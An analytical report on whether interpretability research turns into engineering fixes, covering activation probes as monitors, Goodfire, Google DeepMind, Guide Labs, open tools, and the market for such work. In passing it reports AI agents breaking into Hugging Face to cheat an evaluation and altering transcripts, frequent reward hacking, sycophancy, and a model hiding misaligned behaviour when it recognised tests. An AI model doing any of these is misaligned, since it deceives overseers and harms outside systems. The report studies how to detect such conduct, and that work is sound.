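Another reason is demand for investigations after incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. Researchers ask the same kinds of question about a wrong sum or a reply in Russian. The team's stated aim of finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour could include capability failures, although the incidents that prompted the change were safety failures.

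### Monitors in live systems

Monitors check a model's text or activations while it is training or in use. Lindsey writes that the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that check activations. A natural language autoencoder could be used this way, but the false details in its descriptions might cause false alarms.

Probes are simpler and much cheaper. The model has already computed its activations to produce an answer, so a linear probe adds only a weighted sum. The January digest reports that combining probes with a separate classifier can greatly reduce the cost of guarding against misuse and also reduce errors. One way to combine them is to run the probe on everything and send only what it flags to a larger classifier. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that each stage catches 95% of the harmful conversations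 it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Stage | Conversations read | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Larger classifier | 10,094 | 90 | 100 |

The second classifier, which takes more compute, reads about 1% of the conversations. False alarms fall from 9,999 to 100, but the two stages together miss five more cases. The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms.

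Outside the AI laboratories, the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses a detector built with Goodfire to find personal information token by token, so that Rakuten does not pass private data on to other providers. Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discuss the detector in Latent Space's interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The developers could not train it on customers' data, so they used synthetic examples and had to make it work on real text. It also had to handle English, Japanese and quirks in how the tokenizer splits text.

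This is routine use in a product, although the account comes from the supplier. The detector finds private data in text but doesn't explain or correct a model's failure, so this isn't debugging. Accuracy matters more for a monitor than a list of concepts. The project also fits a broader finding, noted by Latent Space, that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes do better than SAE features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

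### Google DeepMind's turn to practical targets

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic published its new priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other team members, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving problems directly on the path to safe artificial general intelligence. The team planned to choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage and to measure progress by experiment.

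The last of these is a useful practice for debugging, because a researcher can describe a circuit in great detail without learning whether the description helps anyone, as some of the work on letter-counting shows. With a practical target, the researcher can compare the result with what a prompt, a probe or more training data would achieve. But the post sets out a research strategy, and doesn't show that engineers building Gemini, Google's main model, use these tools every day.

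Google DeepMind's open releases are easier to assess. Its Gemma Scope project provides trained SAEs for its open Gemma models, so outside researchers don't have to pay to train their own. The team also contributed to the shared circuit-tracing work described below.

### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from outside organisations would examine its models from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Transluce, and two groups that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Apollo Research and METR.

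*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing Goodfire's main task as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use their company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The outside groups working with OpenAI can receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring records, depending on what an assessment needs, and can talk to the staff responsible.

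Access of this kind would remove a common obstacle for outside researchers. To trace a failure to its source, they may need a version of the model from before the failure appeared and the data used to train it between then and the failure. Goodfire had both for Olmo. With OpenAI's models, Goodfire could also look for a problem during a training run, when the developers can still change the data or the reward.

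Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking is a behavioural problem, but it also distorts capability measurements, because a model that cheats on a coding task can earn the same score as one that solves it.

Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He contrasts the programme as a whole with an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

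Apollo's published terms are more specific. It will produce two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. If Goodfire's work is mainly for internal use, OpenAI could fix a fault that Goodfire found without outsiders learning how much the diagnosis helped.

The arrangement followed a summer of security incidents. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's models had caused breaches inside and outside the company. That is good evidence that OpenAI wants this kind of analysis. The assessment has not yet established whether it helps to correct a model.

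### Silico: an agent that runs the experiments

Goodfire launched Silico, its commercial platform, in April 2026. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a profile of the company on a conference website, describes Silico as an agent that takes a research goal from the user, plans the experiments, runs them across several computers, monitors their progress and returns the results for inspection. Its tools include probes, SAEs, causal analysis and data attribution. Users can investigate features and unexpected predictions, or repeat published research on their own models and data.

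This could help with the problems that Beekman observed. A team whose fine-tuned model had lost its mathematical skills would not have to write the code for every comparison or set up each run by hand, but it would still have to judge whether the result was right. The AI agents in *EvalRx*, for example, found a working repair but did not correctly explain the failure. A user who reads a convincing explanation from an agent needs to see the control experiments too.

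Goodfire expects most of the early demand to come from post-training, the stages in which developers turn a base model into a finished product. In the Latent Space interview, Deng gives the example of a company that customises a model and finds that it has learned noise from the data or has not properly learned the intended task. These problems resemble the failures in this report, but Deng is describing a market rather than failures that Silico has fixed.

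Goodfire makes larger claims on its page for language-model developers, where it says its methods can predict failures before deployment and correct them "without retraining from scratch". It cites two of its own research projects, both described in earlier sections. The first reduced hallucinations by 58%. Goodfire says this caused no loss on performance benchmarks, although MMLU fell by two points. The second used a probe to rank preference pairs for OLMo 2 7B, then repaired the model by changing the data and repeating the preference training.

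In both research projects, Goodfire's own specialists repaired open models, so the results do not show how well a customer's engineers would do with Silico. Testing that would require similar teams to work on the same failures with and without Silico, as in the trials Barez and colleagues propose. OpenAI's use of the platform will be a demanding test, but Goodfire's researchers will again operate it.

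Goodfire has also shown that the engineering behind steering scales to very large models. During the interview, its staff steered Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, while it was running. They turned on a feature for Gen-Z slang across several layers, and the model could still use its tools. However, a user could get slang by asking for it, and changing a model's style is easier than repairing a missing skill.

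### Clarity: a model with named concepts

Guide Labs instead builds a model that is interpretable from the start. Its platform, Clarity, opened in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Clarity runs on a chat version of the company's own model, Steerling-8B, so developers cannot use it to debug other models.

Clarity looks like an ordinary chatbot with extra panels. The model writes in chunks, and clicking on a chunk shows the concepts that contributed to it. A second panel lists passages from the training data that resemble the chunk. Users can also search for a concept, turn it up or down with a slider, and compare the new answer with the original. In one demonstration, the model wrote about land animals when asked about African fauna, and about fish when the concept "Marine Sea Life" was amplified.

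Guide Labs concedes that users can often get the same effect as amplification by changing the prompt. It argues that suppression is more useful because prompts are less reliable for keeping something out of an answer. When the model described a computer scientist as a man, suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. The company suggests that this makes the chatbot more trustworthy for hiring, but the demonstration didn't test whether the model would rate male and female applicants equally.

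The training-data panel is also easy to misread. It finds text similar to the output, but that text may have had little effect on what the model wrote. Retraining the model without those passages would be a better test, and Rosser and Lee's results suggest that removing them would often change the output little.

Guide Labs has a serious argument for building concepts into the model. In studies it cites, SAEs with random components did as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing, and SAEs trained from different random starting points found different features. If a tool applied after training can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, built-in concepts should be safer.

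The independent evidence on Steerling-8B is discouraging so far. In Basu and colleagues' test on medical hazards, suppressing the relevant concepts worked less well than suppressing random ones. They used the model without the Clarity platform and covered only one medical task. Still, their test measured capability, whereas the demonstrations of Clarity mostly changed an answer's subject or wording.

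### Free tools for open models

Researchers who study open models can use TransformerLens and NNsight, two free code libraries for recording a model's activations and overwriting them during a run. Researchers can do activation patching with either one, as in the Colosseum example in the first section. NNsight can also send an experiment to a remote server, which helps when a model is too large for the researcher's own computer.

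Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features without writing code. It also hosts circuit-tracer, a program for building attribution graphs, which Anthropic released as open source. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrates it on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The user works through these steps:

1. Generate a graph of the features that appear to lead to the answer, "Austin".
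2. Group related features, such as those for Texas and those for capitals.
3. Suppress one group and see how the answer changes.

Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". These changes match the proposed chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof, which seems right for a single prompt that the model answered correctly. For a question the model gets wrong, the same steps could show whether it had identified the state.

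In August 2025 the website accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens, generated graphs for the small models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and did not yet allow steering on Qwen. Those limits were adequate for short factual questions, but a coding agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens. Organisations that otherwise compete have kept developing the tools together. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the open research group EleutherAI and Decode published joint work on circuit tracing. For that work, four teams divided up the testing of 11 designs for the networks that supply the features.

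A more recent addition handles larger models. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an Anthropic method for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, in this case how changes to an activation affect what the model computes later. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. Their J++ lens first sorts each layer's activations into clusters:

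J-lens matrix = average of the Jacobians at all positions

J++ lens matrix = sum of (learned weight of each cluster × Jacobian of that cluster)

The learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as the state in the Dallas question, more reliably than the original lens. Anyone can download the code or try the lens on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model through Neuronpedia. The team asks readers to treat the results as they would preliminary experiments a colleague shared at a lab meeting, so an engineer with a failing model would do well to confirm a reading by patching before changing any training data.

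## How often a diagnosis becomes an engineering fix

Researchers have traced many failures inside language models. Several of their repairs work in experiments, but few have reached a model that people use. The table compares the eight kinds of failure covered so far and counts a change only if a developer has made it public.

| Failure | Cause found | Research repair | Change kept in released models | What led to that change |
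|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Vocabulary entries missing from the training text | Substituting familiar tokens at the input | Corrected tokenizer bug in Gemma; newer vocabularies | A check of the tokenizer for the bug; probably other aims for the vocabularies |
| Letter and digit errors | Tokens hide letters; digits grouped from the left | Random token splits during training | Digits grouped from the right in Arcee's Trinity | Tests of older models' answers |
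| 9.11 ranked above 9.8 | Disputed | None that holds across pairs of numbers | None specific to this error | No link on record |
| Wrong sums and products | Misjudged carries; no running sum | Training on the running sum; a built-in calculator | Written reasoning and code tools | Their use in many other tasks |
| Wrong facts | Fact not stored, not retrieved or not used | Training rewards based on probes | Search; training to decline | Ordinary engineering, some of it before the diagnosis |
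| Two facts not joined | Linking fact emerges too late or too weakly | Puzzles as training data; repeated layers | Written reasoning | Its use in many other tasks |
| Skills lost in fine-tuning | Old skills often suppressed before they are erased | Subtracting part of the weight change | None on record | No link on record |
| Odd habits from training data | Mistranslated pairs, skewed preferences, a faulty reward | Filtering the data or adjusting the reward | OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its data | Word counts |

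In three of the eight cases, public accounts link a diagnosis to a change that the developer kept. Google corrected Gemma's tokenizer, Arcee grouped digits from the right, and OpenAI removed the reward behind its models' goblin habit, though that habit was not a capability failure. None of these diagnoses required reading activations. Anthropic's work on language switching comes closest to a fix that did. Descriptions of activations pointed to faulty training pairs, but Anthropic has not reported whether it removed those pairs.

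### Faults that an engineer can edit

An engineer can read a tokenizer's rules and a dataset's texts, correct a bad rule or a mistranslated example, and see exactly what changed. A model's weights contain no item that can be corrected in isolation like this, because each weight contributes to many tasks. Orgad and colleagues note that a developer needs to know something more specific than that layers 7 and 9 interact.

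In some cases outside language models, a diagnosis of the data has led directly to a repair. Influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's performance. In 2017 researchers used them to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In 2025 another group used them to discard harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original set.

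Tracing a failure to the tokenizer or the data still doesn't guarantee a fix. Deleting merge rules from a finished model's tokenizer broke normal tokens, and when Rosser and Lee removed the training examples that seemed responsible for a habit, the habit remained. A correction to the data or the tokenizer also usually takes effect only when the developer trains again, so OpenAI's discovery came too late for GPT-5.5.

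It also helps if the person who finds a fault can reach the person who controls the model. OpenAI investigated its own models, and Land and Bartolo's report reached Google's Gemma team. Most of the other diagnoses come from researchers who studied open models they had not built. They could publish a repair, but the developer had to notice it, reproduce it on a newer model and decide it was worth keeping.

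### Where the other repairs are lost

Many repairs work on too few prompts. The transplant for 9.11 corrected the model's answer for one of two pairs of numbers, and the best layers for back-patching differ from question to question. According to Orgad and colleagues, many studies of a model's mechanisms look only at the next token, whereas people ask models for long answers. Zhang and colleagues write that finding a circuit still takes a lot of manual work and that the methods often don't carry over to other prompts, tasks or models.

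Repairs can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one at a time, and measured social bias and general knowledge. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge, but its MMLU score dropped sharply outside that range. Even within the range, the effects were hard to predict. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views moved the model's answers on immigration by about 22%, compared with about 4% for an immigration feature.

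A more useful result from the same experiments was that steering with a neutrality feature reduced bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with little loss of ability. The researchers still concluded that a steered model would need careful evaluation before anyone deployed it. For a developer with millions of users, that means repeating a large set of tests for each feature and each steering strength.

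Steering with SAE features also requires a developer to train the SAE and to edit activations every time the model runs, and Anthropic lists both as significant uses of computing power. In Anthropic's preliminary comparison, prompts changed the model's answers about as precisely as steering did. A prompt requires neither step, and an engineer can often reuse it with the next model, whereas a feature or a substitution table is specific to one version of one model.

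A failure often goes away before a repair is ready. For example, a developer who already relies on written reasoning and code tools gains little from a repair for carrying in arithmetic. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, concedes that fine-tuning or better data is often enough.

The same thing happened when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and found its causes by informal analysis. OpenAI then changed the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to particular weights or activations.

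General remedies are weaker where realistic training data is hard to make. Anthropic initially found no misaligned behaviour in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than SAE features. The researchers used activations in a leading model to make a test more accurate, but users never received a steered model.

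Academic incentives also explain why some diagnoses never become fixes. Orgad and colleagues write that conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". A researcher who has explained a failure can therefore publish right away, and has little reason to spend another year making the fix robust.

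### What surveys of influence measured

No published study appears to count how many repairs developers have adopted. The nearest substitutes measure citations, opinions or reviewers' judgments.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of papers from two leading conferences on language processing, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. They examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability and analysis. Interpretability or analysis work had strongly influenced 22 of the 50, according to a label that the search engine Semantic Scholar assigns to citations.

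Mosbach and colleagues also looked at papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited works of interpretability and analysis. Among those from outside the field, more than a third proposed new methods. People do build on this research, even though the most influential datasets and models mostly draw little on it.

These figures could overstate or understate the influence of research on activations. The study defines the field broadly enough to include purely behavioural analysis, such as tests for stereotypes, which would inflate the apparent influence of work on models' internals. But its network starts from papers published at only two conferences between 2018 and 2023, and much of the work on mechanisms appears at other conferences or in blog posts.

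The same study surveyed 138 people. Almost all (133) considered interpretability and analysis research important, and most agreed that progress since 2019 would have been possible without it but slower. 72% called it very important for research on bias, and 63% for research on reasoning. But for engineering large language models, 31% called it unimportant and 47% only somewhat important. People who worked in the field rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did.

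That last result is surprising, because specialists might be expected to defend their own subject. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists see the average paper, while outsiders mainly see the famous ones. The survey is weak evidence about companies, because 41% of the respondents were PhD students and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research.

Zhang and colleagues collected more than 200 papers for their 2026 survey of practical methods. They still consider it unclear whether any practical task requires analysing mechanisms, or whether this is just an alternative to other methods. The survey shows that researchers have tried a wide range of repairs, but it does not track how many lasted, since it includes papers for the results they reported, regardless of what happened to the methods later.

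Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer object that the work was not actionable enough. The share would probably be higher in the field at large, because people who submit to such a workshop have a reason to stress practical uses. Orgad and colleagues also count an action as well validated if experiments show that it works, even if no developer has adopted it. On that basis they rank model editing among the most actionable research, but there is no public record in the eight cases of a developer using it to correct a released model's facts.

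### Why nobody can give a rate

Nobody knows how often a diagnosis becomes a fix, because nobody knows how many diagnoses researchers have made or how many of those changed a product. The published record distorts both numbers, in different ways.

Researchers tend to publish only the repairs that work, which makes research repairs look more reliable than they are. But a team at a company that finds a bad batch of data and removes it the next day has no reason to publish the fix, and may not want competitors to know how it trains its models. The public record therefore probably understates the number of engineering fixes.

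Even a complete list of changes would not establish how much credit interpretability deserves for them. Google might have found the Gemma bug without outside help, and Arcee's engineers might have chosen the same digit grouping after their own tests. A company could settle this for its own models by logging, for every failure it investigates, the tools its engineers used, the first evidence that pointed to the cause, and the change they kept, but nobody has published such a log.

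The eight cases are not enough to estimate how often a diagnosis becomes a fix. Even if they were a random sample of failures, finding no documented fix prompted by activations would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 37%. They are not a random sample, because researchers chose which failures to study and write about, often picking ones that were famous or easy to reproduce.

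### The dispute over practical yield

Critics conclude from the same record that the field has produced very little. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the returns "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. The essay describes several methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model performed one task, but the explanation fitted less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

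The essay also gives a reason to expect such results. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can only work with an explanation a few paragraphs long. An explanation that short has to leave out the rare cases, where many failures occur. If a short explanation were complete, engineers could presumably replace the model with something much smaller.

This argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model but weaker against debugging, because an engineer fixing one failure can ignore almost everything else the model does. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked although the researchers understood very little of the rest of the model's computation.

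The essay's target is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. It recommends representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns across many neurons at once, much as probes and steering vectors do. The eight cases give this preference some support. Researchers have explained addition almost neuron by neuron without producing a fix that anyone ships. Goodfire's probes reduced hallucinations in an experiment, even though they explain very little.

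Some people within the field share part of the criticism. Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, says that models still make silly mistakes that interpretability has not been able to fix, such as giving half a decade as 2.5 years. Belinkov, who worked on the study that describes arithmetic as a bag of heuristics, sees such insights as one of the field's main products so far. He also mentions a partial success with models that handle both images and text. These models count objects less well in pictures than in text, and interventions while the model ran narrowed the gap. Google DeepMind's team writes that it is disappointed with ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own year of work on SAEs.

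Defenders reply that the benefits come late and indirectly. Their best example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. State-space models, an alternative to the usual design, replace attention with a running summary of the text, and older versions had no equivalent of the induction head. Orgad and colleagues write that its discovery directly influenced Mamba, a state-space model that selects at each token what to keep in its summary. Potts credits the same discovery with two other designs, H3 and BASED. The discovery thus influenced how people build models within a few years.

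Other items on the defenders' list count as interpretability only under a broad definition. Potts includes the informal study of attention that led to better ways of encoding word order, and argues that all major innovations come from analysing how networks behave. If interpretability includes every careful look at a network, it has obviously been useful, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether a company should pay people to study circuits. Potts also acknowledges that he still cannot point to a success story in safety.

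Bau (2025) argues in *In Defense of Curiosity* that models offer a chance to study what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even without a practical reason. Bau compares this to Galileo's chance around 1600, when Venetian glassmakers had a practical trade in spectacles. Galileo ground the same glass into better lenses and pointed a telescope at Jupiter, which had no practical use, and what he found changed astronomy. This argument may well justify the research, but it isn't evidence that the research will produce fixes. Many other curious people in the history of science found nothing new.

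How long to wait for a diagnosis to lead to a fix is partly a matter of judgment. Many of the diagnoses in the table date from 2024 or later, so it is too early to expect much from them. Causal tracing and ROME date from 2022, and many successors have appeared in the four years since, but there is no documented case of a company using them to correct its model's facts. The obstacles, which include damage to the model's other abilities, are well understood, and more time alone will not remove them. Orgad and colleagues make a better case for patience by listing failures that persist in larger models, including hallucination and catastrophic forgetting. A specific diagnosis can help more with failures that general remedies keep failing to fix.

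### Does debugging speed up capabilities?

Some safety researchers have the opposite worry, that interpretability will help companies build more powerful models sooner. Orgad and colleagues consider better performance a legitimate aim, but they cite Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) among the posts that treat it as a "dual use" problem, in which research meant for safety also advances capabilities.

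Little in the debugging record supports this worry. Repairs for arithmetic, factual errors and two-hop questions have mostly been limited to experiments on small models, and the improvements that users noticed came from written reasoning, tools and more training. Grouping digits differently may help a model add, but it is a minor change compared with those.

Basic discoveries and work on efficiency are a better reason for concern. Mamba is a general design for language models, so whatever the discovery of induction heads contributed to it directly improved capabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to make models cheaper to run. One identifies the attention heads that retrieve details from long texts and lets the other heads keep only a short record of earlier tokens, which saves memory. Another removes layers that barely change the activations passing through them. A third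 stores the less sensitive layers at lower numerical precision. A developer can use the savings to serve more people or run a larger model.

Interpretability deserves only some of the credit for these savings. Many of the methods rank parts of a model by a simple measurement, such as the size of an activation, and engineers seeking efficiency gains would probably have tried that anyway.

The claims that interpretability has done little for safety and that it speeds up capabilities are compatible, since a discovery might improve capabilities without improving safety. But they need separate evidence, and a long list of failed repairs supports only the first. The evidence that would matter most for the second is inside AI companies. If researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic routinely used activations to rescue training runs, the effect on capabilities could be large, and outsiders might see only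 that the next model was better.

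## Whether debugging is what customers pay for

If AI companies use interpretability to rescue their own training runs, they save money but nothing is sold. The best-known supplier in the small market outside those companies, Goodfire, advertises interpretability to model builders largely as a way to debug their models. The public evidence does not show that debugging brings in most of the revenue. The clearest example of a customer using interpretability in a live product is a monitor, and three of the four partners Goodfire named in announcing its $150 million funding round work in biology or medicine.

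| Use | Named users or partners | Published price or saving | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | OpenAI | Silico costs $1,000 per user per month | Goodfire and OpenAI |
| Monitoring | Rakuten | $185 instead of $200,000 per million exchanges | Goodfire; other researchers also find that probes need little computing |
| Audits and investigations | OpenAI; Anthropic, with its own staff | None | The AI companies |
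| Explanations for regulated industries | None | None | Goodfire's argument alone |
| Control of style and behaviour | None | None | Suppliers' demonstrations |
| Scientific discovery | Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Prima Mente | None | Goodfire |

### Goodfire's products and prices

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the page advertising its Silico platform, invites customers to "understand and debug" their models. The company made a similar pitch to investors when it announced an earlier round of $50 million. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, argued then that no one knows how to fix AI models because no one understands how they fail. That overstates the problem, since OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to their cause by counting words.

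Ho makes the case more fully in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. When ordinary software crashes, a programmer can read a stack trace, a list of the steps that led to the crash, and Ho wants something similar for neural networks. The essay's main example is GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before release that the model felt "off", and Ho suggests that better tools might have let the company trace this impression to a cause in time, which is plausible but untested.

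Goodfire charges companies $1,000 per user per month for Silico, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Goodfire's own engineers also run research projects for customers, which can easily cost seven figures. A $1 million project would cost about as much as a year of Silico for 83 users.

These prices do not show what customers want. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main uses, scientific discovery and "intentional model design". The design category includes monitors and new training methods as well as debugging, so even total sales would not show how much revenue came from debugging.

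### Investment and the talks with OpenAI

Goodfire's funding is much better documented than its sales. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round in early 2026, at a $1.25 billion valuation. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The announcement gives no revenue figures.

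Investors pay for a share of what they think a company will earn later, so a company with very small sales can have a high valuation. At the list price, 1,000 Silico users would bring in $12 million a year, about 1% of the valuation.

In November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times that valuation. OpenAI's leaders had turned to Goodfire after the summer's security breaches. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the two companies also discussed a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts.

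The talks are weak evidence of demand for debugging, although they show that OpenAI took interpretability seriously. In the breaches, capable agents misbehaved, which is a different problem from a model that can't multiply. Altman's interest in Cammarata also suggests that OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire's researchers and ideas as much as its product. A purchase would have made Goodfire an internal team, whose work would no longer produce sales. It would also have given OpenAI a company that its rival Anthropic had backed.

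### The price of monitoring

A developer can check every conversation by having a second language model read it, but a second model of similar size could double the cost of running the service. Goodfire calls this approach slow and prohibitively expensive. By the company's own figures from October 2026, monitoring a million exchanges costs about $185 with probes and $200,000 with a language model.

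The cost difference matters most to companies with a lot to check. Anthropic's investigation of its models' cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each cost as much to check as one of Goodfire's exchanges, checking them all would cost about $89,000 with probes and about $96 million with a language model. Agent transcripts can be far longer than ordinary exchanges, so the real costs could be much higher.

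*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes need very little computing. Its probes detected conversations that might lead to serious harm about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the computing. One of the paper's researchers, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, also worked on Goodfire's reward-hacking probes, so the paper is not entirely independent of Goodfire.

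Work at Anthropic suggests that the $200,000 figure is a comparison generous to probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% as large as the model it protected. A developer satisfied with a probe's accuracy could therefore use a small classifier instead of a large one.

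Suppose that the $200,000 pays for a judge as large as the monitored model, and that cost rises in proportion to size. The small classifier would then cost:

2% × $200,000 = $4,000 per million exchanges

The probe is still about 22 times cheaper, but it saves about $3,800 instead of $199,800. This estimate may not apply to other tasks. Goodfire reports that its reward-hacking probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning. A small classifier that only reads text might miss them too.

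Rakuten's detector for personal information is the best example of a paying market for such monitors, although Goodfire has not published what Rakuten pays. Latent Space notes that probes add almost no delay and don't require the customer to host a second large model. Both advantages matter to a company that uses a model without training one.

Monitoring can also lead to debugging. Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. When cheating is that common, stopping each attempt is less useful than finding which tasks encourage it. Goodfire proposes using the probes to identify broken or impossible tasks so developers can fix them before training continues. It is still studying how much this would reduce the cheating.

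### Investigations after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look inside the model, but Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that nobody appears to have done so. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Neither "activation" nor "interpretability" appears in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. The main model was a research version that METR could not query, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

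METR found that the agents had successfully altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out more convincing alterations that it had missed. That is a good reason to pay someone to read activations, which are harder for an agent to edit than text. But OpenAI also concluded that the monitor it now uses to read models' written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Running this simpler tool would probably have been enough to prevent the incident.

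OpenAI has since brought Goodfire in as one of four outside assessors. Its rules for assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter because OpenAI has considered buying one of them. Anthropic does much of this work itself. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently invested heavily in investigating incidents and explaining their causes to the public. This shows demand for interpretability, but Anthropic meets it with its own salaried staff, so suppliers earn nothing from it.

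### Explanations for regulators and control of style

A bank that refuses a loan or a hospital that relies on a model's diagnosis may have to explain the decision. Ho argues that tracing how a model reached an answer could become essential in medicine and finance. So far, no contract for such explanations appears to be public, and Mayo Clinic, Goodfire's best-known medical partner, works with the company on research.

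One obstacle is that an explanation for a regulator has to be true of the individual case. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders and the names of SAE features aren't reliable enough for that. A doubtful explanation is still useful as a lead for a researcher, who can check it later, but a bank can't send one to a customer it has refused. For many financial decisions, the bank could instead use a simple scoring formula that anyone can check by hand.

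Customers have little reason to pay for control of style, because they can already get it easily by writing a prompt, as with the Gen-Z slang in Goodfire's demonstration. In the Latent Space interview, Mark Bissell gives a more promising example, removing the pro-government political bias in Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. A company that builds on one of these models might pay for this if it didn't damage the model's other abilities. Bissell describes the bias as a common reason for wanting such an edit but does not name a customer who has bought one.

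### Discoveries from models of biology

Companies and institutes also train models on DNA, cells or medical images. These models can learn patterns that no scientist has described, but they often output only a prediction. A user can't ask such a model in English what it has learned, so prompting isn't an easy alternative to interpretability. Customers may therefore want to understand the model for its own sake, whereas a customer debugging a chatbot mainly wants the errors to stop.

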